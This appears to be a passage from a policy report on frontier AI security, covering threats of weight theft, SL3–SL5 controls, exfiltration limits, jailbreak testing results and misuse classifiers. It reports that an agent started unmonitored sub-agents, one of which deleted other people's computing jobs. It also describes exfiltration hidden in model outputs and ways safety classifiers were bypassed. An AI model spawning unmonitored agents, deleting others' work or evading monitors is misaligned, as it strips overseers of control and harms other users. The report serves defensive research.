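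Earlier in the year, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic found a flaw in the platform they used. It gave them a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw stayed open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and cut off their access within 90 minutes. The contractors could question the model but not copy it. Mowshowitz thinks the main worry in such a case is distillation, since someone could have saved the answers and trained another model on them.

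The OpenAI engineer arrested in October is accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used, and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached the weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). A recorder threatens algorithmic insights much more than weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to sweep its offices regularly for surveillance devices as part of ASL-3.

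### From business systems to weights

A break-in at a company's business systems does not show that the intruders could reach its weights. Companies connect payroll, email and sales software to many outside suppliers, which makes that software easy to attack. They are supposed to keep weights in a separate part of the network so that someone who breaks into payroll cannot move straight from there to the weights. Cathedral's agents may not have come close to the weights, and a company whose salary records were stolen could still deserve an SL3 rating.

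The stolen information could still help a thief get closer to the weights. Salary records might help a spy choose whom to bribe. Internal messages can reveal which engineers approve access to the weights, where the company keeps its copies, and how employees usually word a request. A thief who can write from a real employee's account has a better chance of getting the second approval. The hackers who took the F-35 plans advanced in the same way.

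Researchers who break in to show that it can be done also tend to stop once they have succeeded, whereas a state could keep 100 people working on the same target for a year. It is worrying that a small company's agents could get as far as they did in half a day, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much further they would have got in a year.

Some secrets are worth stealing even without the weights. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies' unpublished discoveries posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. A mathematical discovery may fit on a few pages, so limiting how fast data can leave a network would do almost nothing to prevent its theft. A company could therefore reach SL4 for its weights and still lose such a discovery through an employee's email.

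### Why the absence of a known theft is weak evidence

No developer has announced that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model. A theft could still have gone unnoticed, because a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer's model keeps working and customers notice nothing.

At least one AI laboratory seems to have assumed that its models had not been stolen because no Chinese models resembled them. In a conversation relayed by Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a security official there said that the laboratory had seen no such models and was not worried about Chinese theft (Washington Times, 2024). Jeremie Harris, also of Gladstone AI, found it strange to expect spies to display stolen models on public leaderboards. The absence of similar models is weak evidence, because an intelligence service could run a stolen model privately, for example to find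 flaws in foreign software. A Chinese model that did resemble an American one would not prove theft either, because its makers might have distilled the American model or had the same ideas themselves.

The lack of public reports of theft is more reassuring if thefts are likely to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a particular model. If nine in ten thefts become public, the absence of a report lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If only two in ten do, the chance falls only to about 26 percent.

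Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that it would detect every theft. It learned about the contractors' stolen key from someone outside the company. In another case, described in its August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company noticed only after one of them had deleted many of other people's computing jobs, and it has no monitoring record to show what that agent was trying to do. Both cases concern the use of models rather than access to weights, which Anthropic may watch more closely, but a thief who deleted nothing would not give the company that kind of warning.

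State hackers have also breached organisations with much more experience of keeping secrets. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several American agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), they used Artex, a tool that automates attacks with AI and can target several organisations at once. The breaches were discovered, so even skilled intruders do not always stay hidden. Still, it would be surprising if a company at SL3 could keep out hackers who had breached networks that the CIA uses.

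A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet to protect an investigation or avoid alarming investors. The lack of a reported theft is therefore not enough reason to think the weights are safe, though none of this is evidence that a theft has happened.

### An independent test

A developer could test its defenses directly by creating a fake file as large as its real weights, storing it under exactly the same protection, and hiring an independent team to try to steal it. Only a few executives would know about the exercise, so that the security staff would behave as they normally do.

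In 2024, Anthropic said its ASL-3 measures would include having outside teams simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Employees have no good reason to open a fake file, so an alarm on one should produce few false warnings. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, and its February 2026 list of notable controls includes neither measure, though it may have carried them out without listing them.

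The team's resources should match the security level the company claims. For SL3, RAND's figures suggest a team of ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. At least one of them should start with an ordinary researcher's account, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. For SL4, the exercise would cost up to $10 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

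Testers cannot do everything a state does. They cannot lawfully threaten an engineer's family or tap a telephone network, and they may not have a supply of zero-days. The company could make up for some of this by giving them some access at the start. For example, it could give them full control of one engineer's laptop, as though a zero-day had already worked, and see whether the remaining defences stopped them. Government hackers with classified knowledge of foreign methods could design the harder tests. Rosen's proposal that officials share such knowledge would help here too.

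A successful theft would be stronger evidence than a failed one. If ten people with $1 million stole the fake weights, nobody could reasonably say that the company was at SL3. If they failed, the company might be secure, or the team might have missed a weakness that a better team would have found. A pass would be more convincing if different teams repeated the exercise, especially after the company had moved its weights to new data centres.

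Companies have let outsiders examine other parts of their defences. In early 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic reported publicly while withholding some details. Giving outside testers similar access would answer Anthropic's complaint that RAND had none. Testers who had read the six blacked-out caveats could say whether any of them mattered without revealing them.

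The company could then publish how many people attacked it, how long they had, how far they got and how long its staff took to notice, without giving thieves useful instructions. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI went through the same exercise, customers and governments could compare them. They can't do that with the current reviews, which cover only two companies and were written by people who never got inside.

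## What state-proof security would take and cost

No developer could protect its weights at SL5 today, because some of the buildings and chips it would need do not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a developer would have to build. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

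The draft contains 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. Nearly all come from a general catalogue published by NIST, the US government's standards agency, and the task force adds instructions for AI companies. A finished standard would include many more controls, since this version covers only what takes years to prepare, mainly secure buildings, suitable hardware and vetted staff.

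### Why a company in a hurry puts it off

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough only if developers have already done the slow work. A company can install new software in weeks, but it cannot quickly rebuild a data centre with radio shielding, and it cannot add a security feature to a chip after the design has gone to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor to help keep their memory private, and chipmakers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip.

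A developer would have to start paying for state-proof security years before it has a model that needs it, while its rivals spend the same money on computing power. If it waits until the danger is obvious, extra money will not make up for the lost preparation time.

Another cost is lost sales. The network in Thiergart and colleagues' draft has no outside connections, so a developer that followed the draft could not sell access to the protected model over the internet. They had in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more as a researcher than as a product. RAND described an alternative that would allow sales, a sealed device that holds the weights and returns answers but cannot release the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

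### Five controls and the attacks they stop

In the draft, the weights sit in a weight enclave, a group of machines in a single building. The enclave is part of a larger isolated network where most of the research happens.

The simplest way to steal weights is to run a small program that reads them and sends them out. Thiergart and colleagues would block every program in the enclave except those that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and the AI chips would check the signatures. Nobody could write new code and run it immediately. An attacker might still combine several approved operations in an order that leaks data, which current chips cannot prevent.

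An attacker might instead take over the server that houses the AI chips. The server can normally read the chips' memory, so a single flaw in its operating system could expose the weights. Under the draft, each chip would control access to its memory and block even the server's administrator. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it only after blocking the server's access.

Computers also give off faint radio signals that a spy can use to work out what they are processing. The draft requires filtered power lines and shielding around the secure area. The racks that hold the weights get their own enclosures, which weaken signals by 100 decibels, or to a ten-billionth of their power. The enclosures might also stop an advanced model from sending messages by varying its own emissions.

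Shielding does not stop a bribed engineer, so at least two authorised people must be in the secure area at all times, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. One of the two must have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting, which the company repeats every 13 months. But a private employer can lawfully check much less than a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

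The defence against sabotage through training data is the weakest of these. All outside data would stay in a physically separate area until software had screened it, and people would review at least some of what the software flagged. But according to the draft, even the best detectors cannot reliably catch poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker, and fixing this will take research breakthroughs. A company could therefore meet every requirement in the draft and still train its model on data planted by a foreign agency.

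### How long a secret copy would take

The draft's last defence against theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Because the limit is in the hardware, it still works if an attacker has secretly taken over the computers inside.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the limit open. RAND suggested that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave an isolated network at SL5, or about 1.6 gigabytes a day. Suppose a model's weights take up 4 terabytes, with 16 bits for each number. The time a thief needs is the amount of data to copy divided by the amount that can leave each day unnoticed:

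| What the thief copies | Size | Time using the whole allowance | Time using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 4,000 GB | 6.7 years | 67 years |
| A copy rounded to four bits per number | 1,000 GB | 20 months | 17 years |
| A quarter of the rounded copy | 250 GB | 5 months | 4.2 years |

A thief could hardly use the whole allowance without researchers noticing that their own results were not getting out. Even so, five months is uncomfortably short for a model that can automate AI research, and its developer might want a lower limit. A four-year theft of an ordinary model is probably harmless, because much better models will be available by then.

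The limit is much harder to apply to a model that serves customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who controls the servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. If a one-terabyte model sends out about a terabyte a day, the theft could take a day. They propose checking the answers on separate, trusted machines. With the same random seed, a model should choose almost exactly the same words, so a hidden message shows up as a series of unlikely choices. In their tests, this cut the share of traffic a thief could use to below 0.5 percent, which would stretch the theft to more than 200 days. They tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the best commercial ones.

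A developer could also send out less data. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes keeping the strong model in an inner data centre and a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, in both that centre and an outer one. The inner centre sends only what the outer one needs to correct the weaker model's guesses. In an optimistic case, this would take a tenth of a bit per token, so 100 trillion tokens would take 1.25 terabytes, compared with 125 terabytes at ten bits each.

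The author, who is not a security expert, guessed that there was a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. How well the limits work depends largely on how much text a model produces over its lifetime. AI agents that work for hours produce a lot, but most of their intermediate reasoning could stay inside the data centre.

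Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic as part of ASL-3, and expects to lower the limits until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

The calculation covers only theft through the cable. Someone might carry a drive out of the building, or intercept one of the encrypted drives that the draft lets companies use to move weights between sites. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own limit, a thief who has broken into all ten can copy it ten times as fast. A thief could also distil the model from its answers, or steal research methods that fit in a short document. An attacker who controls the servers may not need a copy, because they can use the model on those servers.

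### What strict security would do to research

No frontier developer has published a measurement of how much strict security slows its research. Ladish's estimate that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget was a guess, and so was Aschenbrenner's suggestion that America could keep working at 90 percent of its speed.

Fewer people could work with the best models. RAND's design for SL3 would already let only 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 use them freely on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Those who kept access would work more slowly, because they would need approval for new experiments and tools, and a false alarm could lock them out until someone cleared it. If an experiment takes a day and its result determines what to try next, a two-day wait for each approval would cut a researcher's output from five experiments a week to fewer than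 two. A researcher with several unrelated experiments would lose less, because they could all be submitted for approval at once.

Researchers would also lose familiar software. RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review even at SL4, because they depend on so many other programs. A company could write its own replacements, but new software has had fewer users to find its flaws, so some replacements might be less secure than the originals.

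The draft standard could also make training harder. Each enclave must fit in one building, and enclaves may not connect directly to one another, so a developer that wanted to train one model across several sites might have to exchange updates on physical drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make such training impractical, and they are asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to use instead.

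Some safety researchers expect these restrictions to slow safety research more than capability research. Limits on access would hinder much of the most promising safety work, which involves experimenting on the strongest available model, for example by trying out new safety training or looking for ways past the systems that monitor it. Researchers would also find it harder to share results with other teams, and might not be allowed to use the newest models as assistants, which will matter more as those models get better at research.

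The argument is strongest for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Interpretability researchers need access to the weights, so the draft puts their work inside the enclave, where they could not write and run code interactively. RAND noted that popular interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's rules even at SL3. Researchers who only need to ask a model questions could work from outside the enclave and would be much less restricted. Capability researchers would also be affected, since training and fine-tuning the protected model happen inside the enclave.

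Which research the security measures burden most would depend partly on the company. It could put safety experiments first in the queue for approval, or build secure tools for interpretability before any others. A company in a race might instead prioritize other work over safety.

### Whether it would work

RAND's experts disagreed about whether strict security could stop a state, with some thinking SL3 enough and others thinking even SL5 would fail.

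State-proof security is difficult partly because nobody outside a state's hacking agencies knows how many zero-days it has. RAND cites an earlier study in which the typical zero-day went undiscovered by outsiders for about five years. Defences that hold against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty. RAND therefore recommends independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

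If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each independent layer, two layers let through 25 percent of attempts, four let through about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. But the layers may be less independent than they look. If one administrator could open four of the eight, and the attacker had an even chance of recruiting that person, the figure would rise from 0.4 to about 3 percent. Whether someone thinks SL5 is achievable therefore depends on whether they expect hidden connections between the layers.

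The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were generally the ones that would hurt productivity most, so a company in a hurry can find expert support for skipping them.

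They agreed much more about where to begin. Many independently stressed sound, modern security foundations, and they overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it. A developer can start on both without resolving the disagreement about SL5.

Even a company that builds all the required protections may not know whether they work. Under the draft, its own security chief or site manager would certify the secure buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

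### Who could share the cost

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that the US government do much of this work through a national programme. The programme would last two to three years and be led from the White House. Nevo, who wrote the plan, also led the RAND study that defined the security levels.

Like Ladish, Nevo thinks competition discourages companies from doing enough alone. Companies would also bear only part of the harm from a breach. For instance, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer.

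Under Nevo's plan, government researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and agencies would help companies screen staff and protect them from threats. American intelligence and military hackers would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot use. The government would first build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. These sites could also hold a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories.

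Another IFP proposal would have the government form a security partnership with the industry, speed up permits and help finance new energy supplies. Developers already want power and permits, so this might be easier to agree on than a security programme alone.

Nevo says the sprint need not slow AI progress, because it would make SL5 available without requiring anyone to use it. That makes the plan easier to accept but leaves the hardest decision for later. Public money can pay for shielded buildings, but a company that moved its research into them would still work more slowly than a rival that did not. Each frontier developer would have a reason to wait unless the government required all of them to move at about the same time.

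Anthropic has started some of the research itself. In April 2026 it began two "moonshot" projects, one to build a mock-up of a highly secure research environment and the other to verify that its servers' answers come from the right weights. In May it postponed the first deadline from mid-month to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

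By October Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was running work on them to see how much productivity it would lose. It has not published the results. The prototypes did not include equally strong physical security, so they cannot show the full cost of SL5. The company planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and had begun adding the necessary controls to its real systems.

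The verification project went further, producing a prototype that works on the servers that handle customer requests. For the project, Anthropic also began to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. This is progress, since Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, had tested verification only on small models.

Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate the work of large research teams, or dramatically speed it up, as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so even if it succeeds, the models that most need this protection may lack it for a year or more.

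## How well safeguards against misuse hold

Customers can misuse a model even if its weights are perfectly protected. Safeguards against such misuse have improved quickly at some companies over the past two years but remain weak at others.

### Five layers

The layers differ in what they catch and what they cost:

| Layer | Failure it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | A plainly harmful request | Some refusals of harmless requests |
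| Classifiers | A request that gets past the model's refusals | Extra computing, and blocked users with legitimate work |
| Access rules | A stranger seeking the most dangerous abilities | Identity checks, delay, and no access for people who cannot pass |
| Account monitoring | Repeated attempts, or a harmful task spread over many conversations | Stored conversations and investigators, who may act only after the user has received help |
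| Rewards for jailbreaks | A weakness that the developer's own testers missed | Payments, and staff time to check and fix each report |

Trained refusals add almost no running cost, but they are too weak to rely on without other safeguards. OpenAI tested two of its 2026 models with jailbreaks meant to get help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of the requests, and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5 percent.

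Classifiers are separate from the model, so a jailbreak that overcomes the model's refusals does not disable them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made this point after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken its Fable 5 model. The company said some of the answers the researcher shared had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

Access rules let a developer give known customers capabilities it withholds from everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks. Anthropic expected to block Fable 5 from helping security professionals break into systems, which is part of their ordinary work, until it could limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.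 However, a dishonest customer who passes the checks, or a thief who takes over an approved account, gets the less restricted version.

Account monitoring works partly because finding a new jailbreak usually takes many attempts. In one of Anthropic's tests, participants sent 226,000 requests and found two serious weaknesses. A customer who sent that many requests from one account should stand out. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. But someone who copies a published jailbreak needs only a few requests, and may have a harmful answer before anyone looks at the account.

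Rewards for reporting jailbreaks work better or worse depending on who takes part. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. A developer that relied on public rewards alone could overestimate how strong its safeguards are.

### What classifiers cost

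Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They also caused it to refuse another 0.38 percent of a sample of real conversations. Customers would notice the added refusals, and a company short of chips would notice the extra computing.

Both have fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, because some harmful answers are recognisable only beside the question. It caught more than the older system but used about 50 percent more computing. To save money, the researchers added a cheaper first classifier that checks everything and passes only what looks suspicious to the second.

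Suppose the expensive classifier costs 3 cents per thousand exchanges and the cheap one costs 1 cent. If the cheap one checks everything and passes a tenth to the expensive one, the total is 1.3 cents per thousand instead of 3. The cheap classifier can be oversensitive because it sends a harmless question for a second check instead of blocking it.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on signals the model already produces while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues say the whole system uses 40 times less compute than the single large classifier. If the 2025 figure is a fair baseline, that is roughly 1 percent of the compute needed to run the model. The system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

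At that rate, the classifier blocks 500 exchanges in every million, down from 3,800 at the earlier rate. Almost all the people affected would be innocent, because so few users want to build a weapon. If five of the million exchanges came from someone who wanted to build one, and the classifier caught all five, it would also block 495 others. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* described Claude Opus stopping in the middle of a sentence about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because it had just mentioned biological monitoring.

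Safeguards also restrict some legitimate users more than the average suggests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

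Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. A company in a hurry can instead launch with a less precise one and keep a wide safety margin by blocking far more than it needs to. This blocks some of biologists' legitimate work, which is better than putting the public at greater risk, but the company has a strong reason to narrow the margin as customers complain.

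### Eleven months without classifiers

A classifier can block misuse only in the traffic it screens. Anthropic first released a model with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors judge and test its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

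A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and the logging of suspicious requests for the contractors, so monitoring could not make up for the missing classifiers. Anthropic's systems in effect treated the contractors as trusted staff, although outside vendors had vetted them. Many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped even someone trying to make known kinds of weapons. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic thinks a person planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

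The Next Web does not report how Anthropic noticed the gap. The gap closed in the same month that an outside tip revealed the contractors' stolen key to Mythos Preview. Both cases involved the same platforms, but the two discoveries may be unrelated.

Anthropic then had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations could have served a good or a bad purpose.

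This is fairly reassuring, but the 62 transcripts were only the ones that Sonnet 5 flagged as suspicious. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If a contractor did that well enough to avoid being flagged, their transcript would not be among the 62.

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as very low, without considering the feedback platforms. In August it raised the February rating to low. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more worried that the mistake implied a greater chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found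 a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak.

Outsiders could hardly have detected the problem, because anyone testing the public model would have found the classifiers working. In about August 2025, three months after the gap opened, Stein-Perlman wrote that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same one. No other developer has published anything comparable, which could mean they have no such gaps or have not looked.

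### How long a universal jailbreak takes

The best evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, because its testers do not work for the AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave the times as ten minutes for the older model and seven hours for the newer one.

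The institute still found weaknesses in every system it had tested. Progress was also uneven. Getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content, evidently because developers had concentrated on the danger that worried them most. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

Safeguards against hacking later reached a similar level. In spring 2026, Davies's team got past those on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which probably describes the same test, reports that the team's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including during long tasks that the model carried out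 as an agent.

A jailbreak that takes a few of the world's best testers six hours to find could take a novice months, or the novice might never find it. This difficulty is much less of an obstacle for a group that can hire an expert, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, using it takes no skill until the developer fixes the vulnerability. Automation may also shorten the search. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

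Jailbreaks took longer to find in Anthropic's own tests. Participants took 27 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak for its older classifiers, and 100 hours to find the only one for the version that reads questions and answers together. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system produced answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version just before the final one, using automated tools and substantial effort. These times depend so much on who does the testing and what counts as success that they cannot show whether Anthropic's safeguards are stronger than OpenAI's.

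### The same attacks on four models

A fairer comparison tries the same attacks on every model, as the nonprofit research group FAR.AI did in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and another 500 chosen by experts. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking.

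| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert attempts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds. All four costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The gap between $58 and $14,000 is so large that errors in the method probably don't affect the ranking, and Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost gave the same ranking.

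A score of zero is weaker evidence of security than it may seem, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often the strongest. It also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, although the UK institute's experts had found one. So the two best models in the table resist the common attacks that an amateur might try, but a skilled team could still get through, since an attacker can keep trying different methods and needs only one to work.

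FAR.AI's May 2026 test of a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced worse results than any in the table. The model refused every direct harmful request, but *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attacks needing little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested. The three attacks took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest used a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model without changing it, so the company had either not tried to fix a known weakness or had tried and failed.

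That test also shows why a developer's own refusal figures can be misleading. DeepSeek's model would have scored perfectly if it had been tested only with direct requests. In 2025, xAI said that Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests, even with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent, though he acknowledged that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow. The company said it had added filters but did not explain what they were.

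He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their safeguards, while Google DeepMind had published almost none. A year later, the two companies that had explained their safeguards the least had the two weakest models in FAR.AI's comparison. Four companies are too few to prove a connection, but it makes sense to distrust a safeguard that its developer will not describe.

### When the weakest model sets the risk

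Someone who gets a refusal from one model can try another. FAR.AI therefore argues that everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest frontier model available. Stein-Perlman uses similar reasoning to play down the problem for individual companies. In his view, a developer only has to ensure that its model adds nothing to the help people can already get from open-weight, badly guarded or stolen models.

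Both arguments depend on how capable the weakly guarded models are, because the danger depends on the most dangerous help an attacker can get from any model despite its safeguards. Suppose the best model could give help rated 10 on some scale of danger, and a weakly guarded rival could give help rated 6. If the best model's safeguards hold, attackers get help rated 6, and better safeguards on the rival would reduce the danger further. If the best model's safeguards fail, attackers get help rated 10 whether or not the rival's safeguards improve.

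Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else. If so, Fable 5's classifiers prevent harm even if xAI protects Grok poorly. This benefit lasts only until a poorly protected model has the same abilities, which takes perhaps four to seven months for hacking.

The weakest model may also differ by subject. Grok 4.5 did worst overall, but experts found no universal jailbreak that worked on it for biological weapons, compared with ten for Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

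A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32 percent under one kind of attack and 49 percent under another. An attacker might do better with a weaker model that keeps its capabilities after a jailbreak, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did almost entirely.

Searching for a model with weak safeguards takes time and may attract attention, because each failed attempt leaves a record with another company. If one service's strong safeguard makes an attacker try three others, three more monitoring teams have a chance to notice. They have no such chance if the attacker starts with a downloaded model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

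### Why competition has not weakened all of them

Anthropic and OpenAI greatly improved their misuse safeguards during two years of intense competition, while their weights stayed vulnerable to theft by states. This seems to be the opposite of the expected effect of racing, which should weaken misuse safeguards more than protection against theft because the safeguards protect no trade secrets. A likely reason for the difference is that classifiers became cheap and a company can retrain one in weeks, whereas a shielded data centre takes years.

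Cost does not easily explain the weak safeguards elsewhere, since Google is one of the richest companies in the world. More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards either. Davies found that capability scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The UK institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a publicly described defence that other developers already use.

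Racing could affect how much effort developers put into safeguards. A company trying to catch up may prefer to put its engineers on the next model, and some customers want fewer refusals. *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*, from the hosting company Fireworks AI, advertises that the model refused none of 840 security tasks. Many of the company's customers presumably want that for lawful reasons, but criminals would want it too.

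The eleven-month gap is less obviously connected to racing, because one wrong setting caused it and a company without rivals could have made the same mistake. Still, a company that adds models, platforms and contractors quickly has more settings to get wrong and less time to check them. Regularly sending test requests through every route to a model, including internal ones, would have exposed the gap with little effort and without delaying a release.

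FAR.AI plans to retest models as developers release them, which should help show how much racing affects safeguards. If Google and xAI fix the known weaknesses within a release or two and keep up with their rivals, competition was not much of an obstacle and publicity was enough to prompt the fixes. If the weaknesses remain, governments could require the defences that other developers already use. FAR.AI has written a minimal standard for this and says governments could, for instance, apply it to the models they buy.

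## Whether models are released before their dangers are measured

Developers often release models before they have good evidence of how dangerous those models are. This is partly because testing is hurried, some tests take longer than the gap between one model and the next, and other tests have become too easy to measure what the models can do.

### Why testing takes time

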